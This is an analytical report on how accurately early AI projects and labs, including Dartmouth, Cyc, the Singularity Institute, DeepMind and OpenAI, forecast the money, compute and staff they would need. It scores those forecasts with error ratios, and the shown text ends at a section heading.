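# How well early AI labs forecast the money, compute and staff they would need

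## What labs forecast and how to score it

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large artificial intelligence models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text, images and code. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. When founders start a lab, and whenever they go back to investors, they have to say how much money, computing power and staff the work will take. Outside researchers make similar estimates, often for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of these figures are now old enough to compare with what the labs went on to spend.

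### Where the money goes

Large models run on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI. The up-front cost is capital spending, which buys lasting assets such as chips and buildings. The yearly cost is operating spending, which covers expenses such as power, rent and pay. A lab that rents its chips from a cloud company avoids the up-front cost and pays by the hour.

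The chips first do training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs are good. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Training compute is the number of operations in the run that produces the finished model, and it leaves out experiments and the serving of users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn it into dollars like this:

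cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second takes about 112 million chip-hours, which cost about $225 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilization of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which puts the cost of the same run between about $120 million and $560 million.

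Labs use most of their research compute to run small-scale trials, generate artificial training data and train models they don't release. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

Labs also pay for staff and for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four large models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. That split is partly guesswork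 because it relies on press reports of figures that Anthropic gave investors.

### Pledges, budgets, plans and requirements

People at labs talk about resources in four ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A pledge is a promise of money, such as the $1 billion that backers promised OpenAI at its founding. We can score it by how much of the money arrived. If only half arrives, the fundraising fell short, but we can't tell from that whether the full sum was the right amount for the work.

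A budget is the money a lab plans to spend in a given year. Epoch AI, for example, cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. Anyone can score a budget once the year's accounts are published, if the accounts list the same expense.

A plan is the quantity of chips, power or staff that a lab intends to have by a given date. For example, OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it intended to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, according to the Chinese financial reporter 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Until 2030, an outsider can judge only whether the company is on schedule.

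A requirement is what AGI itself would take, in dollars, chips or researchers. Most people care about this figure most, but nobody can settle it at present. Scoring a forecast of it requires knowing how much labs had used by the day they reached AGI. Since AGI has no agreed test, two people looking at the same model can disagree about whether that day has come or is still years away. Spending so far can still show that a forecast was too low. Suppose a founder wrote that AGI would take $10 billion, one lab has since spent $50 billion trying, and the founder still says AGI lies ahead. Then $10 billion was too low for the route that lab took, though we don't know by how much. A forecaster can also make the forecast scorable by replacing AGI with something measurable, such as a score on a named exam, but it then predicts only what reaching that score would take.

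So the statements open to scoring today are pledges, budgets and plans whose dates have passed.

### The error ratio

The simplest score is the error ratio, the actual figure A divided by the forecast figure F:

r = A / F

The ratio r of the actual figure to the forecast is above 1 when the forecast was too low and below 1 when it was too high. Averaging these ratios directly can be misleading. If one forecast was ten times too low (r = 10) and another was ten times too high (r = 0.1), the mean ratio is about 5, which suggests a strong tendency to forecast too low. Averaging the base-10 logarithms of the ratios, +1 and −1, gives 0, which correctly indicates no overall tendency in either direction. Averaging the absolute values of the logarithms gives the typical size of a miss, which here is 1, or a factor of ten.

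Distance in time matters too. A tenfold miss on next year's budget is a far worse piece of forecasting than a tenfold miss on a figure ten years away. The yearly error corrects for this. With h as the number of years between the statement and the date it refers to, it is

yearly error = r^(1/h)

Imagine a lab that spends $50 million in 2020. Its founders forecast spending of $200 million in 2024, but the lab spends $3.2 billion that year. The error ratio is 3,200 / 200 = 16. Its base-10 logarithm is 1.2, so the forecast was low by a little more than one power of ten. The yearly error is 16^(1/4) = 2. The founders expected spending to quadruple in four years, which is growth by a factor of 1.41 a year. It grew 64-fold, or by a factor of 2.83 a year, which is twice the expected factor. Whenever forecast and outcome start from the same known base, the yearly error equals the actual yearly growth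 factor divided by the expected one.

The formulas don't work for open-ended pledges, which have no date and so no h. They can also fail for cash burn, which is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it takes in, excluding new fundraising. Burn turns negative once the company starts to make money, and a negative ratio has no logarithm, so it is better to give the miss in dollars.

Labs also revise their forecasts, and each dated version, called a vintage, needs its own score. Otherwise, a lab that corrects its forecast in November of the target year will look as accurate as one that was right three years ahead. With enough scored vintages, a reader can adjust a new forecast by the errors in similar past projects, a method called reference class forecasting.

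The "actual" figure is often an estimate too. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the cluster to 40,000 to 100,000 chips, the run to 90 to 165 days and the price to $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these together gives a training cost of $130 million at the low ends and $1.2 billion at the high ends. All three values are unlikely to fall at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty is smaller, but an error ratio of 1.5 against a figure like this would still mean very little.

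### Figures that do not match

An error ratio of 10 or 20 can come from nothing more than setting one kind of number against another.

The most common mismatch is between training compute and all compute. A perfect forecast of what OpenAI's final training runs cost in 2024 would look about ten times too low if it were scored against the company's whole research compute bill. Which compute to count is also unsettled. Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the compute behind one model, including failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, a much smaller multiple than Denain and Wu's figures imply. Part of the gap arises because a company's research bill also covers work that belongs to no released model. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more in total, according to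 Epoch AI.

The difference between buying and renting compute makes scoring even harder. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Either figure could fairly be called the cost of GPT-4, yet the first is 20 times the second. Pricing training runs at public cloud rates gives estimates about twice as high, on average, as the second method. An owner's yearly cost also depends on how long the chips stay useful. For a one-gigawatt data center, Epoch AI estimates about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Rental prices vary too. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 included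 $5 billion of short-term capacity, at well above the price of multi-year contracts. A lab can therefore forecast its need for chips correctly and still get its spending wrong because it booked late.

Headlines tend to use purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy compute in later years. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from a securities filing of November 2 that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion under its commitments, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate of compute spending, Anthropic would take more than twenty years to spend $895 billion. Only a week earlier, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) had drawn a total of $542 billion to $567 billion from the company's prospectus, so even a commitment figure needs a date and a definition. Some of the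 contracts are also easy to leave. 龙 points out that either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

Company accounts raise a further problem because they separate research from serving customers, which early forecasts usually did not. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's research and development expense was $19.18 billion in 2025, and its cost of revenue, which is largely serving, was $7.5 billion. Research expense also covers more than compute. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives an audited figure of $7.81 billion for 2024, while Epoch AI estimates $5 billion for research compute alone. The score for the $9 billion projection for 2025 therefore depends on which expense it is compared with. The forecast looks bad against all research expense, where r is 2.1, but decent against the $10.59 billion of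 it that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, where r is 1.2. Neither is a perfect match, but the $10.59 billion is much closer to what the projection was about.

Comparisons between labs need similar care because labs account for cloud sales differently. When a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to a lab's models, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. A sale of the same size therefore added more to Anthropic's reported revenue and costs than to OpenAI's.

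Inflation is the smallest of these problems for recent forecasts. At 3% a year, prices rise by a third in a decade, which is small compared with a tenfold forecasting error. At 3.5% a year, they rise elevenfold over 70 years, so anyone scoring a forecast from the 1950s has to adjust for inflation first.

Forecasts are hardest to score when the organization's goal changes. Founders may forecast the needs of a small research group that, ten years later, sells a product to a large part of the world. Their forecast did not cover the cost of running that product for its users. The cleanest fix is to report two ratios, one for total spending and one for spending on the original purpose. If the accounts do not separate out that spending, the total ratio reflects both how much the organization changed and how wrong the forecast was.

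### Fixed capability and the frontier

The cost of AI can mean the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as matching the best model of 2023, or the cost of staying at the frontier by matching the best model each year. The first falls over time, while the second rises.

The cost of a fixed capability tends to fall, for two reasons that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) sets out as links in a chain. Better hardware gives more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If hardware improves by a factor p each year and algorithms by a factor a, then after t years

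cost of a fixed capability = starting cost ÷ (p × a)^t

Cottier and colleagues use a hardware improvement factor of about 1.38 a year. If, for illustration, algorithms also improved threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $24 million next year and $1.4 million in three years. Using such a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that, on several measures of performance, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

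Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models, by contrast, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. At that rate, a lab that spends $100 million on a frontier run today will need about $1.4 billion for one in three years. That will be a thousand times what it would then cost to repeat today's run, and it will buy a thousand times the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Labs' total spending on compute has risen even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

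Even if a lab spends a hundred times what its founders forecast, that doesn't prove they misjudged the cost of any particular capability. They may have estimated the cost of a fixed target quite well, and the lab may have passed that target and kept spending. AGI is in theory a fixed target too, so the cost of reaching it should fall over time. But the first lab to reach it will pay the higher cost at that time, so an estimate of the money AGI requires could mean either that cost or a later, lower one if it gives no date.

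## AI projects before OpenAI, from Dartmouth to DeepMind

Some early AI projects specified a team, a budget and a date, so their forecasts are easier to check than a lab's promise of AGI with no date.

### Dartmouth, Cyc and the Singularity Institute

In September 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) called for ten people to work for two months. The four promised only a "significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves, though people often retell the proposal as a plan to solve AI in one summer.

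The Dartmouth group asked for $13,500, or about $150,000 in today's money, and Rockefeller approved about $7,500, according to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*. The error ratio of 0.56, the amount approved divided by the amount requested, measures only the group's fundraising. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, Robert Morison, one of the foundation's directors, had doubted that it would pay for anything so visionary. Philanthropy Roundtable credits the grant with starting a field. But the summer's only substantial working program was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought it with them when they arrived partway through, so the workshop's best result was largely funded from other budgets.

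Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense by having people type it in. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) estimated that hired data enterers would need 30,000 working days, or about 150 person-years, and hoped to finish the project in roughly a decade. They based the estimate on a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. The researchers themselves were to enter the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common sense, at a much slower pace.

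Ten years later, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the project had used a person-century and that its staff had written about a million rules by hand. That was 0.67 of the original estimate of 150 person-years, but staff continued to enter data by hand. Later totals at neonvagabond.xyz are 2,000 person-years, $200 million and about 30 million assertions. The labor total is 13 times the original estimate, partly because the project's goal had grown well beyond one encyclopedia. Lenat and colleagues were more clearly wrong about speed. They expected data entry to get much faster as the system began to suggest analogies with what it already held. On these rough totals, the staff averaged about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project. Lenat had also predicted that Cyc would eventually learn by reading on its own, but it never did so well enough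 to replace manual entry.

The third plan was far more ambitious and had far less backing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, wanted to build a program that would improve itself until it was smarter than people. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would support two programmers for three years. He wrote that an institute with $100 million to $1 billion should definitely succeed. His target date was 2010, and he said that even the orders of magnitude of these sums were guesses.

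The Singularity Institute opened that July, and his estimates soon fell. In an email that September, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, he expected the whole project to cost less than a big company had spent on the Y2K computer bug, but added that he could be badly wrong. The largest companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Y2K, so this was still a high ceiling. By January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another member of the mailing list, asked where the funding and staffing plan was.

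By 2011 the Institute had built no such AI. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes research on the effects of AI and a yearly conference with about 1,000 attendees. Its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, about salaries and fellowships that come to about $400,000 a year, and spoke of an AI-building team as something for the future. On that budget, nobody ever tested whether $100 million would have been enough. The Institute had once guessed on its website that its AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010, in a passage that *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes, but it said the date depended heavily on funding. Because the funding never came, the forecast is very hard to prove wrong.

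### DeepMind's first investors

The Institute's conference did help another AI company raise money. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the conference and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

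McDowell (2026) reports a talk at Stanford in which Hassabis described the business plan he pitched in 2010. Step one was to solve intelligence, and step two was to use it to solve everything else. He recalls that the investors were confused. The plan as he describes it gives no figures for budget, staff or compute, and nobody seems to have published a fuller version from that year. There is therefore no founding forecast of DeepMind's costs to check for accuracy.

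Hassabis has said in several interviews that DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as a twenty-year project, which would put it around 2030. He now gives it about a 50% chance of arriving by then. But he was recalling the original forecast long after the founding, and people tend to remember the predictions that still look good.

DeepMind's first funding came to £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*. That would pay twenty people £50,000 a year for two years, with nothing left for computers or rent. The founders may have wanted more. One early backer, David Gammon, agreed to invest only if they came to his home and also persuaded his wife and three sons, the youngest of them in middle school. They went because they feared they might otherwise raise nothing, according to Blockworks, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The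 Infinity Machine*. The £2 million therefore shows what investors would risk on AGI in 2010, rather than what the founders thought they needed.

### Why they sold to Google

According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, DeepMind had adequate funding at first and then became more and more constrained. Thiel, its most important investor, had liked the company partly because so few people believed in the idea. By late 2012, about two years in, he had stopped putting in more money because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but the first is easy to believe.

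Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis was not keen to join a large company, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising, and Google could credibly promise enough compute. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, but it was doubtful that he could raise enough without Thiel's support.

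The £400 million Google paid for DeepMind went to its shareholders rather than its research budget. The research depended on what Google spent afterwards.

Around 2019, according to the review, DeepMind's leaders underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers add compute and data, and for a time they fell behind OpenAI. Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. They never published a figure that we could score, but in effect they forecast too little compute for language models, even though Google could have supplied more.

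### What the company accounts leave out

DeepMind's UK company has to file accounts every year on a public register, Companies House. For the years in which it grew fastest, the main figures are roughly these:

| Year | Staff and related costs | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £105 million | £40 million | about £100 million |
| 2017 | £200 million | £54 million | about £300 million |
| 2018 | £398 million | £103 million | £470 million |
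| 2019 | £468 million | £266 million | £477 million |

The first two losses differ somewhat before and after tax. Staff costs rose about 4.5-fold in three years, or by 65% a year. That figure is useful because payroll is hard to hide, but the other columns need much more careful interpretation.

DeepMind's revenue came mainly from Google and other companies in the same group, which paid it for research. In 2020 that revenue tripled to about £826 million, and DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million. Its costs rose by less than a tenth, so nearly all of the swing from a large loss to a small profit came from higher payments within the group.

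Parent companies often pay a research subsidiary its costs plus a fixed margin, partly to satisfy tax authorities. With C for the subsidiary's costs and m for the margin, the payment and the profit are

revenue = C × (1 + m)

profit = C × m

Under such a contract, the subsidiary's profit rises with its spending. DeepMind's 2020 figures are consistent with a margin of about 6%. The profit would therefore reflect how much DeepMind spent, and is not a sign that AI research had started to pay for itself.

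In 2019 DeepMind's parent group wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The group had been lending DeepMind money to cover its losses, so adding the £1.1 billion to the losses of earlier years counts much of the same money twice.

DeepMind's accounts are least reliable as a guide to compute. Adding its 2019 loss to that year's revenue gives total costs of about £743 million, 63% of which went to staff. Epoch AI estimates that compute made up 70% of Anthropic's costs in 2025. Much of that difference must be real, since models were far smaller in 2019 and DeepMind had no public chatbot to run. But some of it may come from the price Google charged DeepMind for its chips. A parent company can supply compute for free, at what it costs to own the hardware, or at the higher rate an outside customer would pay. DeepMind's accounts would show different costs in each case for the same experiments.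 Rivals couldn't see how much compute DeepMind used either, and in a July 2017 email OpenAI's leaders had to guess at other labs' chip counts.

To get from the accounts to the real cost, we would need two further terms:

full cost = reported costs + (value of compute used − amount charged for it) + unpaid work by the parent's staff

A hypothetical lab pays its staff £400 million and uses £600 million worth of compute, but its parent charges it only £100 million for the compute. It gets no other help, so its accounts show costs of £500 million, while the full cost is £1 billion. If the founders had forecast £1 billion, they were exactly right, but scoring them against the accounts would give an error ratio of 0.5 and wrongly suggest that they had asked for twice what they needed.

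The problem got worse in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. Much of the combined lab works in California, so the UK company's payroll no longer covers all its staff. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped aside as head of the lab in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three engineers at the lab said that power was shifting to California and that Google was absorbing the lab into the rest of the company. If they are right, even Google will find it harder to say what DeepMind costs, because more of the work won't belong to any single unit.

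### The price of independence

Hassabis said in a recent interview that keeping DeepMind independent in 2014, rather than selling it, would have required $7 billion of investment, which was not available at the time. This is the closest thing there is to a founder's estimate of what DeepMind needed, but it is little use as a forecast because he already knew what AI labs had gone on to spend.

The $7 billion sum is at least plausible, and would probably have lasted an independent DeepMind into the early 2020s. The UK company's costs from 2016 through 2020 were about £2.6 billion, or roughly $3.4 billion at the exchange rates of those years. An independent DeepMind would also have had to pay market prices for its compute and cover its costs before 2016 and after 2020.

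It is harder to say whether investors would have provided the money. The LessWrong reviewer points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent company could raise enough, though with difficulty. Both did, but they raised most of their money years later, after language models had attracted investors, whereas in 2014 DeepMind could show potential backers a program that played old Atari games.

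Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference, and that he worked for several years to spin it off or at least let it run independently. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), he and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to the plan, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. Google never agreed, and the talks ended in 2021.

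Hoffman's pledge would not have funded DeepMind for long. DeepMind lost about $1 billion in 2017 and 2018 combined, even with Google paying for its research and setting the price of its chips. Within about two years, the founders would have needed other investors or a contract under which Google kept paying for much of the work.

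## OpenAI's founding budget and its 2017 estimate of the cost of AGI

OpenAI's founders left a much fuller record of what they expected than DeepMind's founders did, because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued the others and both sides released emails. Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, raised the idea with Musk in May 2015 and a month later suggested starting with 7 to 10 people. The lab opened that December as a nonprofit. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, from Google, led the research.

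### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). On November 22, 2015, Musk wrote to Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. The published emails contain no list of salaries or chips that adds up to $1 billion. The figure appears to have been chosen for recruiting and publicity, and nobody seems to have worked out what the research would cost.

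In the launch announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) carried, the founders wrote that donors had committed $1 billion and that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

By March 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI. The total of about $135 million gives an error ratio of 0.14 against the $1 billion and 1.35 against the original $100 million. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk says he gave roughly $38 million, including rent he paid on the office. Since the others gave about $90 million, his promise required him to give about $910 million, and he gave about 4% of that. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter and stopped in the middle of the 2017 talks about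 the lab's future, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Part of the shortfall arose because OpenAI set up a company in 2019 that could take investors' money, which left few people with a reason to donate. Contributions fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020.

The nonprofit's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* and Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* summarize, cover its first three full years well. The amounts here are in millions of dollars, and the 2017 cloud figure comes from EncycloReader:

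| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 15.4 | 30.6 |

One donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. Contributions by pledge date were about $53 million in 2017 and $30 million in 2018. From 2019, the new company had most of the staff and costs, so the nonprofit's tax returns are no longer a useful guide to OpenAI's finances.

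OpenAI spent about $91 million over the three years, or 9% of the announced $1 billion, so the founders were roughly right that it would spend a "tiny fraction" of the money. Altman and Brockman's $100 million would have covered almost exactly those three years. We don't know how long they meant it to last, but it was a good budget for starting a research lab.

OpenAI's founders misjudged the cost of staff and found out within weeks. In November 2015, Brockman was sending job offers with a salary of $175,000. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000, or 57%. Brockman described the raises in a February 2016 email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

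The founding budget also left out the cost of computers to run commercial products, a cost that hardly existed yet. OpenAI wrote in its application for tax-exempt status that it did not plan to play any role in developing such products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

### From ideas to computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers lacked key ideas, which he considered the main obstacle to OpenAI reaching AGI. He said computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought the ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of chips were "very worth getting" but mattered less.

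OpenAI bought computing power accordingly. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it three years of cloud computing for $10 million, against a list price of $60 million, on condition that OpenAI help promote Microsoft's tools. Musk hated the condition, and Microsoft dropped it. The offer shows that both sides had in mind a scale of about $3 million a year in cash. In 2018 alone, OpenAI spent three times the price of the whole three-year deal on cloud computing, some of it with Google.

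Sutskever changed his mind because of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight. OpenAI was training a program to play it, starting with a simpler one-against-one version. On June 12, 2017, he explained to Musk why the lab suddenly needed more chips. Until recently, a large cluster had only let a lab run more experiments side by side. He thought this was of little use, so a university could keep up with Google. Then several groups worked out how to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, which let a lab with a big cluster run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and said that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times.

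Each experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota already used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger, "possibly more". He wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

Sutskever was right to add "possibly more". According to EncycloReader, OpenAI rented 128,000 CPUs in the summer of 2018 to train its Dota program, about a hundred times the figure from the year before. His lower bound of ten times held, but a budget based on it would have been too small.

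### The email of July 12, 2017

A month later, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer message, "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The message contains more checkable forecasts than anything else from the early labs.

He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are doing in longer experiments and simply use a bigger model when experiments are shorter. Hardware speed therefore determined, he thought, which breakthroughs were within reach. Researchers were still missing several key ideas, but he expected them to find the right algorithms once they could run the relevant experiments in about a week. This was a change from 2016, when he had treated ideas as the scarce input and hardware as an aid.

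He wanted to expand the cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in capital spending and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. The capital spending comes to about $2,700 for each of the 4,400 extra GPUs, enough for a consumer graphics card and its share of a server but not for the chips that Nvidia sold for data centers. By March 2018 Nvidia had changed its terms to push companies away from the cheaper consumer cards.

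OpenAI doesn't appear to have bought the cluster. According to Siviq, all the equipment on the nonprofit's books at the end of 2018 had cost $1.9 million. OpenAI rented computing instead, and we can roughly estimate its spending in the twelve months after the email by adding half of its 2017 cloud bill to half of its 2018 bill. That comes to about $19 million, against Sutskever's ceiling of $17 million to $18 million, for an error ratio of about 1.1. His figure was close as a one-year budget, but we can't tell how many GPUs the $19 million paid for, and OpenAI would have had to pay again to use rented chips the following year.

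Sutskever saw good reason to think that new chips for highly parallel work would make deep learning hardware ten times faster each year for the next four to five years. It would then have been 10,000 to 100,000 times faster by 2021 or 2022. Nvidia's best chip in mid-2017, the V100, had a peak of about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second for this kind of arithmetic. The H100, which followed in 2022, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14. That is eight times faster in five years, or 1.5 times a year. The H100 is nearly 50 times faster than the V100's predecessor, the P100, still far short of 10,000.

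This is by far the worst forecast in the email. It also affects all the others, because Sutskever was counting on faster chips to make the experiments bigger. Because chips improved by only 1.5 times a year, labs that wanted much bigger experiments had to buy or rent many more chips.

**Capabilities.** He expected that by July 2020 robotics would be "completely solved", AI would have proved a long-standing unproven theorem and would consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing but unable to pass the Turing test. Convincing chatbots arguably arrived on time with GPT-3, which OpenAI opened access to in June 2020, or about two years late with ChatGPT. AI systems have since met his predictions about theorems and programming competitions, but years after his date, and robotics is still not completely solved.

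His short-range forecasts from that summer were also too optimistic. In June he wrote that OpenAI would solve one-against-one Dota within a month. It took about two months, and OpenAI's program beat the world's best players on August 11. He expected a robot hand to manage at least one of three tricks within six months, including solving a Rubik's cube one-handed, but in December 2018 Altman was still planning those demonstrations for the following quarter. Sutskever also promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a program misread it, by the end of August 2017, but they remain a problem today.

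OpenAI based its 2017 estimate of when AGI would arrive on its hardware forecast. It expected that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment would use so much compute that there was a real chance of having AGI by morning, if researchers had the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments. That puts AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest, and 2025 ended without any agreement that someone had built it.

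### Staff plans

In the same email, Sutskever proposed growing OpenAI from 55 people to 80 in January 2018, 120 in January 2019 and 200 in January 2020. He wrote that OpenAI was now short of smart people to try out ideas, which seems somewhat inconsistent with the rest of his argument.

On January 31, 2018, Brockman sent Musk a plan to have 100 people at the end of 2018, 300 at the end of 2019 and 900 at the end of 2020. Its headcount was a little lower than Sutskever's for the first year and much higher after that.

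| Date | Sutskever (July 2017) | Brockman (January 2018) | Actual staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 80 | – | 65 to 70, interpolated |
| Start of 2019 | 120 | 100 | about 100 |
| Start of 2020 | 200 | 300 | about 120 |
| Start of 2021 | – | 900 | well under 770 |

The first actual figure is an estimate, interpolated linearly between the 55 people OpenAI had in July 2017 and the "around 100" that Altman gave in a draft announcement of March 2019. The nonprofit's tax return for 2018 lists 113 employees, but that includes anyone who worked there at any point in the year, so it is consistent with about 100 at the end of the year. The last figure is only an upper bound, based on the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023, nearly three years after the date for which Brockman forecast 900.

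Sutskever and Brockman both forecast too many people, and their errors grew the further ahead they forecast. Sutskever's error ratio went from 0.8 at the start of 2019 to 0.6 a year later, while Brockman's went from 1 to 0.4.

One reason is that Brockman's plan assumed money that OpenAI didn't have. He told Musk that the lab was ready to grow massively "given the resources", and that when it lost people it was almost always over pay. According to the tax returns, most of the new money went to computers. Between 2017 and 2018, the cloud bill nearly quadrupled while spending on pay and benefits fell slightly, which reduced pay's share of total spending from 55% to 30%.

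Another reason is that OpenAI needed fewer people than its founders expected. It released GPT-3 in 2020 with far fewer staff than either plan called for. If a shortage of people to try out ideas had been the main limit on its progress, falling at least 40% short of its staffing target should have hurt the lab badly.

OpenAI's founders overestimated staff in their plans, which ran only to 2020, and they also overestimated spending for 2018. The well-known underestimates of money all concern later years, for which nobody seems to have written down a staff plan. OpenAI has since grown to several thousand people, far more than anyone mentioned in 2018.

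### How much to raise

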